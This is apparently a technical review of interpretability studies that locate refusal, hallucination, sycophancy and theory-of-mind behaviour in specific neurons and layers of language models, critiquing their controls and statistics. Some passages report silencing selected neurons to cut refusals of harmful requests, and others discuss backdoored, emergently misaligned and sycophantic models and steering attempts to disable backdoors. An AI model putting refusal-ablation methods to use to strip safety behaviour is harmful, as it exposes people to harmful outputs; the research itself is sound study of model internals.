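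Within layers, refusal is somewhat concentrated in the MLPs in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but much less than the percentages alone would imply. Eswar and colleagues describe it as concentrated there because 77.6 per cent of the top rows from layer-wise relevance propagation in Llama-3.1-8B belong to the two matrices that compute neuron activations. Those matrices contain 66.7 per cent of all the rows, so an even spread would give them that share of the top rows too. In Qwen3-8B, the share is 69.4 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent for an even spread.

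### What ranking within each layer corrects

The within-layer ranking that Eswar and colleagues use for refusal removes differences in scale between layers. Suppose that layers 10 and 30 respond to a contrast in the same way, except that every activation in layer 30 is ten times as large. Ranking units by their raw differences would put nearly all the selected units in layer 30. Scoring each unit by its percentile within its own layer gives the two layers identical scores. Dividing each neuron's difference by its spread, as in the worked example with three invented neurons, has the same effect, because both the difference and the spread are ten times as large in layer 30.

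Even with this correction, more of the selected units can come from a few layers if the behaviour depends on those layers, because some layers may reorder their rows more than others between the two sets of prompts.

Ranking rows within each layer corrects for differences in scale, but it can introduce another bias. In a layer where thousands of rows have almost the same relevance, a tiny random change can move a row far up or down the ranking. Such a layer would show large changes in percentile even if none of its rows had much influence on refusal. The method may therefore favour layers with unstable rankings instead of layers with large values. Using more prompts would reduce this new bias by making the ranks more reliable, but it would not correct a difference in scale.

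Some methods take the same share of units from every layer. Their selections can't show which layers matter, because the researcher sets the number of units from each layer in advance. To find out which do, the researcher has to change the layers and observe what happens.

### Which layers change the behaviour?

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, tried to make language models more original by strengthening some of their weights. They ran each model on prompts that asked for something creative, such as "Surprise me", and on prompts that asked for something conventional, such as "Be precise". In every layer, they scored each weight with a version of the Wanda formula and selected the same percentage of top-scoring weights for each kind of prompt. They then multiplied the weights selected only for the creative prompts by a constant greater than one.

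They measured the result with the Divergent Association Task, in which the model names ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. To find which layers produced the improvement, they first applied the change to only the last few layers, then added earlier ones until they recovered the full effect.

| Model | Final layers needed | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 8 of 28 | 29% |
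| Qwen-2.5 14B | 22 of 48 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 of 28 | 50% |
| Phi-3 medium (14B) | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Phi-3.5 mini (4B) | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 of 32 | 81% |

On average, the researchers needed the last 51 per cent of the layers to get the full effect. When they started from the first layer instead, they needed 78 per cent on average to recover 95 per cent of the effect. The later layers therefore contributed more, but the effect was much less concentrated in them than in the tables for contrastive neuron attribution, and the degree of concentration varied widely between models.

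No single layer recovered the full effect, although the best ones recovered between 50 and 72 per cent of it. These layers were mostly in the middle of the model or somewhat later, such as layer 19 of 28 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. That layer recovered 72 per cent alone, so the effects of separate layers can't simply add up, and several layers must be able to produce much of the same improvement.

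The exact layer counts are uncertain because the measurements are noisy. Changing all 48 layers of the larger Qwen model, starting from the front, is the same as the full intervention, yet it recovered only 94 per cent of the effect. Two runs of the same test can therefore differ by a few percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues ran the layer analysis only on the noun task, so its results may not hold for the longer creative tasks in their study.

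Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, reports a concentration in the middle of Llama-3.2-1B, the same model in which contrastive neuron attribution puts 87 per cent of the refusal neurons in the last three layers. The experiment used 80 prompts, each with one response that people had preferred and one that they had rejected. Chaudhury copied activations from the assistant version of the model into the base version, one layer at a time, and measured the change in

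preference margin = log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

Copying activations in the middle layers increased the margin most, while early and late layers had little effect. Chaudhury also fitted an L1-penalised regression to predict this effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Of the layers, numbered 0 to 15, only layer 8 kept a nonzero weight.

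The regression adds little to the case for the middle layers. The weight for layer 8 is −0.18, so a larger distance there predicted a smaller effect. The distances at neighbouring layers are also probably strongly correlated, so which of them the L1 penalty keeps is partly arbitrary.

The copying experiment is more direct, but its result is puzzling if each copy replaced the whole residual stream. After the last layer, the model only turns the stream into scores for the next token, so replacing the stream there should make the base model score the responses almost exactly as the assistant does. If that changes the margin very little, the two models must already have had similar margins. In that case, a large increase from copying at the middle layers could partly come from the base model's later layers processing a stream they don't normally receive.

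*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* cites Chaudhury among the earlier evidence for safety signals in late layers, but Chaudhury reported an effect in the middle layers. The two papers' results could both be right, because they measure different things. Contrastive neuron attribution compares activations on two kinds of prompt just before the reply, whereas Chaudhury measured how activations from a trained assistant affect the model's preference between complete responses. However, Chaudhury tested only one pair of models on 80 prompts, which is too few to establish that preferences generally depend on the middle layers.

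### A behaviour may be easiest to read after the layers that cause it

The layers where activations best predict a behaviour may not be the ones that produce it. A difference in activations that arises in layer 14 can persist in the residual stream to layer 21, and the layers in between may amplify it or add further signs of it. A probe could then work best at layer 21 even if changing the activations there had little effect on the behaviour.

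An exploratory experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, suggests that sycophancy is easiest to detect about six layers after the attention blocks that most selectively affect it. Probes at layer 21 were the most accurate at detecting whether an instruction had switched sycophancy on or off. But when the experimenter disabled whole attention blocks, disabling those in layers 12 to 16 reduced sycophancy the most relative to the effect on a science test. A probe for parts of speech worked best at layer 2.

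The distance between the most readable layer and the most causally important one depends on how one measures causal importance. The MLP in layer 18 had the largest effect of any block, and it is only three layers before the best probe. When the experimenter instead stored one layer at a time at very low precision, layer 19 was among the most sensitive. The experiment used one model and about 150 questions per score, so it is better evidence that readable and causally important layers can differ than of any particular distance between them.

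The choice of layer should depend on its purpose. A monitor can use the layer where a behaviour is easiest to detect, even if the activations there don't cause it. Someone who wants to change the behaviour should test interventions at several layers, as Panickssery and colleagues did for their steering vectors, because the layer where the behaviour is easiest to detect may come too late to affect it.

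### What training moves and what it leaves in place

A base model already has much the same layer profile as the assistant trained from it. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* repeated its selection in the base versions of both small models. The table gives the share of the top 200 neurons that lie in the last three layers before and after assistant training, and how many neurons appear in both selections.

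| Model and task | Base | Assistant | Neurons in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, refusal | 82% | 87% | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, capital cities | 89% | 86.5% | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 80.5% | 82.5% | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, refusal | 72.5% | 58% | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, capital cities | 61.5% | 68.5% | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, verb agreement | 62.5% | 57.5% | 24 |

The paper concludes that the late concentration comes from the original training on text. This is probably right, but it doesn't show that the base models contained an early form of refusal. The original training would also produce neurons that promote the next word and differences in scale between layers. Either could give the base model and the assistant the same profile without any mechanism specific to refusal.

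An assistant and its base model differ much more in their selected neurons than in the layers where those neurons lie. Only 8.5 to 29 per cent of an assistant's selected neurons were also selected in the base model, a Jaccard overlap of 0.04 to 0.17. The paper takes this to mean that fine-tuning (further training) replaces the circuit but leaves the layer profile in place.

The selections overlap too much to say that training replaces the selected neurons. Two random sets of 200 neurons from either model would usually share none, and even sets with the same concentration in late layers would share only one or two. The actual selections shared between 17 and 58, which means that many neurons kept a high score through training that changed the model's behaviour considerably. The fixed cutoff of 200 also exaggerates the turnover. A neuron that moves from 150th place in the base model to 250th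 in the assistant counts as lost, although its response to the prompts may have hardly changed.

When the sets of prompts are small, such as the eight per side that the paper used for most tasks, the selected activations can also change without any training. To interpret the overlap between the base model and the assistant, one would need to know how much two selections from the same model overlap when they use different prompts, which the paper doesn't report. If that overlap were only 30 per cent, for example, the 29 per cent overlap between the base model and the assistant for capital cities would suggest almost no change from training.

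The selected neurons also differed between the two versions on tasks other than refusal. Refusal had the fewest shared neurons in Llama, but in Qwen verb agreement had fewer than refusal. For capital cities, at least 71 per cent of the selected neurons differed, although developers don't train assistants to give different answers about capitals. Much of the difference must therefore come from something broader than safety training, such as a general change in how the model responds to prompts, or from noise in the selection.

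Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. This seems at odds with wholesale replacement. Some of their models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. Others had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. They also studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to it.

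The two findings are compatible if training has more effect on when neurons activate than on what they do once active. For instance, a neuron that promotes words of apology could keep its output vector and meaning but start to respond to harmful requests. It would then be selected for refusal for the first time, even though the model already used it for apologies. Contrastive neuron attribution records only which neurons have the largest differences, so it can't distinguish such a neuron from one that has taken on a new function. The narrow training behind many of Shone and Dunlap's models may also change neurons differently from the much broader training that produces a general assistant.

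*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), an earlier paper, also found that much carries over from a base model to its chat version. It tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model's activations could reconstruct the chat model's. This worked surprisingly well for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, except on the fewer than 1 per cent of activations that were unusually large. Training Mistral-7B's base autoencoder on another 5 million chat activations made it competitive with one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. The transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, however, so researchers can't assume that a model's internal features survive fine-tuning without checking that model.

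## Does changing the selected activations change the behaviour?

In published experiments, changing the selected activations has greatly altered how often models refuse requests and slightly altered how often they answer trivia questions correctly. It has impaired reasoning about other people's beliefs no more than changing random units did. The size of an effect depends on how the researchers changed the activations, and it is evidence about the selected units only if changing other units has a smaller effect.

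### Ways to change an activation

The simplest intervention multiplies a neuron's activation by a number m while the model runs, so that the neuron adds

m × nᵤ × wᵤ

to the residual stream instead of nᵤ × wᵤ. Setting m to 0 ablates the neuron, 1 leaves it alone and 2 doubles its contribution. Patching instead replaces nᵤ with its value from another run, as Chen and colleagues did for safety neurons. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the later version of their paper, they call this dynamic activation patching.

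These interventions can change an activation by very different amounts. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 51 on positive examples and 49 on negative ones. Its contrast score is 2, but zeroing it lowers the activation by about 50 on every text, including texts that don't show the behaviour. If the model then behaves differently, the cause may be the drop of about 50 rather than the difference of 2 that led to the neuron's selection. Replacing the activation with its average of 50 shifts it by only 1 and removes just the difference. Patching the value from a negative example into a positive one shifts it by 2.

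The main experiments on refusal, hallucination and theory of mind all set either activations or whole rows of weights to zero. They therefore test the constant part of a unit's activity together with the part that differs between the contrasting examples.

Trying several values of m gives better evidence than ablation alone. If a behaviour weakens at m = 0 and strengthens at m = 2, general damage is an unlikely explanation, because damage would tend to change the behaviour in the same direction both times. However, a stronger intervention doesn't always produce more of the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task when added separately, but towards an unrelated task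 when added together. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the results show that such effects are possible but not how often ordinary contrast vectors produce them.

### What an effect has to beat

In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. They built a direction from six questions Anthropic had used in probes for detecting backdoored models. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. Without that comparison, they could have mistaken any change for evidence that they had found the backdoor. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor wouldn't normally know the trigger.

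Each control tests a different alternative explanation for an effect.

| Control | Alternative explanation | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Random units from the whole model | Any change of this size would do the same | Jamaa and colleagues; Eswar and colleagues |
| Layer-matched random units | The method found the right layers, but not the right units within them | Eswar and colleagues; Cavus and colleagues |
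| The lowest-scoring units | The score doesn't rank units by their importance | Jamaa and colleagues |
| Tests of other abilities | The change damaged the model in general | Eswar and colleagues; *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* |

A test of whether steering damages a model's other abilities has to include the kind of output that matters. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to written answers. A multiple-choice answer requires only one correct token, whereas small errors can accumulate over a paragraph.

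Eswar and colleagues also compare both ends of a ranking. They zero the 30 per cent of rows that a method ranks lowest and, in a separate test, the 30 per cent it ranks highest. If the ranking is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm and zeroing the highest-ranked rows should do a great deal. Both tests zero the same number of rows, so any harm from that alone should be similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows that layer-wise relevance propagation ranked highest raised perplexity to 8.3 million, against about 830 for the lowest-ranked rows. With random rankings, both figures were in the hundreds of thousands.

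The high perplexities are hard to interpret. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a perplexity of about 128,000. A model with a perplexity far above that no longer works, and the difference between 600,000 and 8 million matters little. The low end of the ranking is more informative, because there a good method leaves the model partly working while a bad one does not.

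### Refusal after silencing the selected neurons

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, the Nous Research team tested contrastive neuron attribution by setting the selected 0.1 per cent of neurons to zero in eight assistant models. Refusals of 100 harmful requests fell by 36 to 98 per cent, and by less than half in two models. The average refusal rate fell from 87 to 27 per cent. These figures come from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. The changes were much smaller when an AI judge graded each answer from 0 (refused) to 1 (complied), with average increases of 6 per cent for the Llama models and 31 per cent for the Qwen models. The phrase count probably overstates the change in behaviour, especially in Llama, because a model can drop its stock phrases without giving a substantive answer.

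The models still worked. Their average score on a general knowledge test stayed within one point of its usual level, and their answers contained few repeated phrases. But the paper reports no test with random neurons, so it doesn't show how much of the fall depends on these particular neurons.

A fairer control would silence random neurons from the same layers with activations of similar size. The method selects neurons by raw difference, which favours those with large activations, and most randomly chosen neurons probably have smaller ones. Silencing 0.1 per cent of neurons might change nothing if their activations are small, which would make the selected neurons look special even if any equally active set had the same effect.

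The paper reports that the same intervention changed the content of base models' text but not refusal. Its counts are less clear-cut, because refusals fell in seven of the eight base models. In the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, they fell from 35 to 21 per cent, a relative fall of 40 per cent, which is more than in one of the assistants. Six of the base models refused less than 15 per cent of the requests before the intervention, so there was little room for a fall. Amplifying the neurons is a more informative test because it leaves room for refusals to rise. The paper found no refusals in that test, but it gives individual examples instead of rates.

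The base models' results therefore support the view that base and assistant-trained models differ in degree. Assistant training makes refusal much more common and much more dependent on these neurons, but at least one base model seems to refuse partly through the same kind of neuron.

### Refusal after removing selected rows

Eswar and colleagues instead made models refuse more. They zeroed rows of weights that push a model towards complying with harmful requests, then tested the change on 500 harmful requests and 500 similar but harmless ones. As a control for Llama-3.1-8B, they zeroed the same number of rows in each layer but chose the rows at random, making three random choices for each of five categories of request.

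The table shows the results for rows selected by layer-wise relevance propagation. Before the change, the model solved 51 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems and refused about 30 per cent of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Category | Rows zeroed | Harmful requests refused: selected rows | Harmful requests refused: layer-matched rows | Mathematics score (selected rows) | Harmless-but-suspicious requests refused (selected rows) |
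|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% | 29% | 78% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% | 19% | 88% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% | 23% | 68% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% | 0% | 62% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 0% | 68% |

Changing the selected rows produced 46 to 77 percentage points more refusals than changing random ones, so the method found more than the right layers. This is the strongest causal result among these experiments, but part of the gap comes from a drop in refusals in the controls. The unchanged model refused 49 per cent of the hateful requests. Zeroing random rows reduced this to 27 per cent, while zeroing the selected rows raised it to 81 per cent. Zeroing the selected rows therefore added about 33 points to the model's normal rate, and the drop in the control accounts for the rest of the 54-point gap.

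The medical and legal controls are even harder to interpret. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed only 2 per cent of rows at random across the whole model, its mathematics score fell to zero and its perplexity rose from roughly 10 to 32. Zeroing 10 per cent would probably leave the model hardly able to write a sentence, let alone a refusal. A refusal rate of 0.3 per cent may therefore reflect this damage rather than the rows' role in refusal.

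A different comparison avoids much of this problem. Eswar and colleagues also zeroed various numbers of rows chosen at random from the whole model, and kept the row count that produced the most refusals without too much damage to the text. The best refusal rates were 38 per cent for hate, 30 for crime, 12 for medical requests, 7 for legal ones and 5 for adult content. Zeroing the selected rows still worked far better in every category.

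The way the researchers chose the settings favoured the selected rows. They tried 36 combinations of the number of rows and the penalty for harming ordinary text, then reported the one that gave the selected rows the most refusals on the test requests. They used that same setting for the layer-matched rows. But neighbouring settings gave refusal rates only about 10 to 20 points lower, too little to explain the gap.

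### What the extra refusals cost

The mathematics scores fell heavily, although the text remained fluent in the first three categories. Zeroing random rows did as much harm or more. For example, zeroing 1 per cent of rows at random reduced the mathematics score from 51 to about 8 per cent, while zeroing twice as many rows selected for hate reduced it only to 29 per cent. The loss therefore seems to be a general effect of removing rows, not evidence that refusal and arithmetic share a mechanism. Selecting the rows reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it.

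The rise in refusals of harmless requests is more closely connected to the behaviour itself. The edited model refused at most about 4 per cent of the harmless requests that the researchers paired with the harmful ones, so the change was very selective by that test. But its refusal rate more than doubled on harmless requests that sound harmful. The edit apparently made the model react more strongly to signs of harm without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests from those that only sound harmful.

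It is also unclear whether the model refuses or only sounds as if it does. The method selects rows by their influence on the opening words of a reply, and the program that counts refusals also responds to such wording. The method could therefore select rows that make the model apologise and then answer the question, and the program could count those replies as refusals. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, because the edited models also refused more requests in a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harm. That benchmark used the same program, so the result shows that the effect extends to new requests but doesn't rule out the problem. Human readers, or a judge that assesses whole answers, could settle the question.

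The refusal test confirms that a reproducible selection is not necessarily valid. Average activation ranks rows almost identically from one sample to another, but zeroing the rows it selected cut the model's refusals of hateful requests from 49 to 12 per cent. The Wanda score was even more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.9998 between rankings based on eight texts and on 128. Yet zeroing the 30 per cent of rows it ranked lowest raised perplexity to about 360,000.

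A likely reason is that the size of a row's output is much the same whatever the text, so a score that measures this size is very stable across samples. Scores that respond to what the model is doing with a text have to vary more.

Eswar and colleagues claim only that the selected rows are sufficient to install refusal and that random rows in the same layers are not. They don't claim that the selected rows are necessary, because largely different sets of rows had the same effect. They ran the comparison with random rows from the same layers on only one model and with one attribution method, although the selected rows increased refusals in all four models.

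### Accuracy after silencing hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues tested whether H-Neurons affect a model's answers. They silenced and doubled the nine neurons they selected in Gemma 3 4B, using 500 trivia questions and five random seeds. They did the same with seven neurons in the medical version of the model, using biomedical questions. For comparison, they intervened on random neurons drawn in the same numbers from the same layers.

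| Share of answers correct | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | MedGemma 4B, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons silenced | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Silencing the selected neurons in Gemma lowered its score by 2.4 percentage points, or 12 answers in 500. Silencing random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, or seven answers, so the selection made a difference of five answers. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. However, their significance test compares the silenced model with the unchanged one, not the selected neurons with the random ones.

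The p-value reported for Gemma, p < 0.001, comes from McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. With 500 answers and a net loss of 12 correct answers, the test would give p < 0.001 only if no answer had changed from wrong to right, so the calculation probably combined the five runs. If the runs used the same questions, their results were not independent, and the effect is less certain than the p-value implies.

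In the medical model, intervening on seven random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the 0.9-point loss from silencing the selected ones. There is no reason to expect a random intervention to make a model better at biomedicine, so a change of a point or two in either direction seems to be normal variation.

Silencing these neurons lowered accuracy in both models, although one might expect accuracy to rise if the neurons produced false answers. However, accuracy can't show whether the models hallucinated less, because the grading counts an explicit refusal to answer as incorrect. A model that replaced every invented answer with "I don't know" would get the same score. If it also refused a few questions that it had been answering correctly, its score would fall.

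Doubling the selected neurons' activations lowered accuracy, as silencing them did, and in the medical model it lowered accuracy more. That opposite changes had the same effect suggests that both disturbed the model, rather than that these neurons control how much it hallucinates. Counting false answers and admissions of ignorance separately would better distinguish greater caution from damage. Cavus and colleagues also point out that they didn't test any other ability, so they can't rule out a general loss of performance.

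The evidence that these neurons have a specific causal effect on factual accuracy is very weak. The results are still compatible with the finding that the neurons help to predict wrong answers. They also don't rule out the stronger effects that Gao and colleagues reported when they scaled H-Neurons and measured other behaviours, such as giving in to a user.

### Theory of mind and arithmetic

Jamaa and colleagues report the least favourable results for contrast-based selection. They applied the brain-imaging method to eleven language models and five models that also process images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. One contrast targeted theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. It compared ten stories about a character who holds a false belief to ten about an outdated photograph. The other targeted the multiple demand network, a set of brain areas that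 become more active as many kinds of task get harder. It compared 100 sums and subtractions using numbers from 100 to 200 to 100 using numbers from 1 to 20.

For each text, they averaged every entry of the residual stream over all tokens, separately after each layer. They then scored each entry with Welch's t-statistic:

t = (mean on positive texts − mean on negative texts) / √(s²₊/n₊ + s²₋/n₋)

where s² is the variance within a set and n the number of texts in it. They zeroed the 1 per cent of units with the highest t. As controls, they zeroed the 1 per cent with the lowest t and, in 15 repetitions per model, a random 1 per cent. The models then answered multiple-choice questions from three theory-of-mind tests and three tests of mathematical and visual reasoning.

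Removing the top units did not cause a significantly larger loss in performance than the controls on any of the six tests. On MATH, a set of nearly 5,000 mathematics questions, removing the lowest-scoring units caused a significantly larger loss than removing either the top units or random ones. When the researchers swapped the two selections, removing the units found with arithmetic impaired performance on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing the units found with false-belief stories.

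The last result looks more like a failure to separate the two abilities than a sign that the arithmetic contrast found units a model needs for any difficult question, as the multiple demand network would be. Removing such units should hurt mathematics as well as reasoning about beliefs, but removing the selected units hurt mathematics no more than removing random ones.

The strange result for the lowest-scoring units may have a simpler explanation. Jamaa and colleagues describe these units as the least involved in the task, but their formula keeps the sign of the difference, so a unit with a strongly negative t is much more active on the easy problems than on the hard ones. Both sets of problems are arithmetic, so removing such units could well hurt performance on mathematics. Units with a t near zero would have been a better example of units that don't respond to the contrast.

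The random control could also hide a real effect of the selected units, because it may disturb far more of the residual stream than ablating those units does. The stream carries values from layer to layer, so an entry that separates the two kinds of story after layer 10 will often still separate them after layer 11, and the selected units may be the same entries at many layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries after each of 32 layers, or 131,072 units, so 1 per cent is about 1,300 units. Chosen at random, these would affect roughly 1,130 different entries. If each selected entry appeared in ten layers, the selected units would affect only about 130. Ablating randomly chosen entries in the same pattern of layers as the selected ones would test this, but the study has no such control.

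### Why language units gave a different result

These findings contrast with those of "The LLM Language Network" (2024), in which AlKhamissi and colleagues impaired models' performance on linguistic tasks by removing language units. The newer study shares two authors with that paper and was an attempt to extend its preliminary results on mathematics and theory of mind.

Jamaa and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. First, their examples may have been too narrow, since the arithmetic contrast contains only addition and subtraction. They suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For theory of mind, they propose adding a second contrast, between 48 stories about physical or emotional pain and 48 versions without the pain, and keeping only the units that both contrasts select. Second, the outputs of whole layers may be too coarse, in which case researchers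 would have to look at the activations inside each layer.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither fully accounts for the difference from language. The language study also used layer outputs, so these can't be too coarse for every purpose. The strength of the contrast may matter more. A language model processes sentences and strings of non-words differently in nearly every respect, whereas a story about a false belief and one about an old photograph require mostly the same processing. With only ten stories on each side, chance differences in vocabulary and length could easily produce activation differences as large as any specific to beliefs.

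The two studies also scored answers differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the scores the model gave to the possible answers, while Jamaa and colleagues had the model write the letter of its answer. A damaged model might still rank the right answer first but fail to produce a valid letter. Such failures would lower results for reasons unrelated to theory of mind or mathematics, and they could affect the random and lowest-scoring controls as much as the selected units.

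The language result may also be less specific than it seems. Nearly everything these models do involves language, so units needed for processing text in general would pass the test. To show that a set of units is specific to language, researchers need a task that depends little on language and that the model can still do after those units are ablated. Comparing arithmetic with theory of mind was an attempt to show that kind of specificity, and it failed.

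### Neurons chosen without contrasting examples

Researchers can also find neurons worth changing without a contrast set. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons, with no labelled examples of the behaviour. The selection relied on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of those passages, and a readout of what each neuron contributes to the model's output.

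To steer a model, the researchers used a neuron's output vector, wᵤ, as a steering vector. They could add this vector on any text, whereas scaling the neuron changes nothing on a text where its activation is zero.

These neurons matched trained methods at steering but usually not at detection, so labelled examples seem to help more with detection than with steering. A detector has to find whatever distinguishes the two kinds of text, including differences that no human description mentions. Steering may only require a vector that promotes the right words or concepts, and a readable description of a neuron's output can point directly to one.

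Successful steering with a neuron's vector doesn't show that the neuron normally causes the behaviour. For example, the vector may make the model flatter users even if the neuron is inactive when the model flatters them without steering. Only changing the neuron's own activation tests whether it normally causes the behaviour, and a null result is hard to interpret if many neurons contribute, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts. Adding a vector changes the behaviour more easily because its effect only has to outweigh those of the other neurons, which can stay active.

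## Does a selection made on one dataset work on another?

A probe trained on trivia questions can often detect a model's false answers about medicine, even though repeating the selection on medical questions picks mostly different neurons. Researchers can therefore test transfer in two ways. They can apply a probe trained on dataset A to dataset B, which shows whether the probe is useful on new data. Or they can repeat the selection on B and count how many of the same neurons are selected again, which bears on whether the behaviour has a fixed location in the model.

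### How a probe can transfer when the selection changes

Suppose ten neurons all become more active when a model invents an answer, but each also varies independently for other reasons. On trivia questions, this other variation happens to be smallest in neurons 1 to 3, so a sparse probe selects those. On medical questions, it is smallest in neurons 8 to 10, so a new probe selects those instead. Although the two probes share no neurons, neurons 1 to 3 still become more active when the model invents a medical fact, so the trivia probe also works on medical questions, though not as well as one trained on them.

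Selections made on two datasets can also contain the same neurons even though a probe trained on one dataset fails on the other. Suppose that false answers to trivia questions raise the activations of neurons A and B by 1 each, while false answers about law raise A by 1 and lower B by 1. Both neurons separate right from wrong answers on both datasets, so both selections contain them. But a trivia probe that adds the two activations can't detect false legal answers, because the two changes cancel out.

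### Hallucination neurons on new questions

Gao and colleagues trained one probe per model on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open (web searches), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and a set of questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. Any confident answer to a question in this last set must be invented. The table gives the percentage of answers the probe classified correctly, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in brackets.

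| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | **43.1** (50.6) |
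| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The probes scored 3 to 16 percentage points lower on NQ-Open and BioASQ than on TriviaQA, but still beat the random neurons by 7 to 17 points. This is good evidence that they detect something more general than the peculiarities of TriviaQA.

The results on invented entities are more erratic. Four of the six probes did better there than on TriviaQA, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1 per cent, below the 50.6 per cent for random neurons. This result contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that H-Neurons outperform random ones in every model and setting.

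Accuracy on this set is hard to interpret because it depends on how readily a probe flags an answer. If most answers to such questions are invented, a probe that flags nearly everything will score well. In Mistral-7B, even the probe on random neurons reached 80.9 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent on the kind of question it was trained on. Similarly, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B may have ranked the answers sensibly but flagged too few of them.

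### A useful ranking with the wrong cutoff

A better test measures both how well a probe ranks answers and how well its cutoff works. Cavus and colleagues measured both in Gemma 3 4B, training a probe on each of three datasets and testing it on the other two. The table gives the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, with the balanced accuracy in brackets. Guessing would give 0.50 on both.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
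|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 (0.712) | 0.868 (0.781) | 0.721 (0.653) |
| BioASQ | 0.626 (0.502) | 0.969 (0.913) | 0.646 (0.500) |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 (0.622) | 0.809 (0.540) | 0.702 (0.676) |

Every probe ranked answers better than chance on every dataset, but some transferred better than others. The TriviaQA probe scored higher on BioASQ than on its own dataset, while the BioASQ probe dropped from 0.969 to 0.626 when tested on TriviaQA. Part of the reason is that right and wrong answers seem to be easier to tell apart on BioASQ, where all three probes scored highest. The BioASQ probe's much lower scores on the other datasets also suggest that it relies partly on something specific to the biomedical questions. Small differences in the table mean little, because the NQ-Open probe scored 0.628 on its own dataset in one run and 0.702 in another.

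The BioASQ probe has a balanced accuracy of about 0.50 on both of the other datasets, which is no better than guessing, although its AUROC is clearly above 0.50. To see how this can happen, suppose that a probe gives three correct answers hallucination probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three false answers 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4. The false answer has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs of one correct and one false answer, so the AUROC is 0.89. But if the probe flags only answers above 0.5, it flags none of them, so it is right about every correct answer and wrong about every false one, and its balanced accuracy is 0.50. Lowering the cutoff to 0.32 would flag two of the three false answers and no correct ones, raising the balanced accuracy to 0.83.

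The BioASQ probe must therefore have put nearly all the answers to the new questions on the same side of its cutoff, or split them in a way unrelated to whether they were right. The first is more likely, because the probe still ranked the answers better than chance. Its cutoff could be wrong because the neurons' activity is generally higher or lower on the new questions, or because the share of false answers was different in the training data.

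A researcher with some labelled answers from the new dataset could reset the cutoff, but how much this helps depends on how well the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones. The NQ-Open probe has an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ but a balanced accuracy of only 0.54. If the scores for right and wrong answers were normally distributed with the same spread, the best cutoff would raise the balanced accuracy to about 0.73. The BioASQ probe has an AUROC of 0.626 on TriviaQA, so under the same assumption even the best cutoff would give only about 0.59, and the probe would remain a poor detector of false trivia answers.

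### Do the same neurons come back?

Cavus and colleagues also compared the neurons selected using each dataset. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open selections shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open selections shared none.

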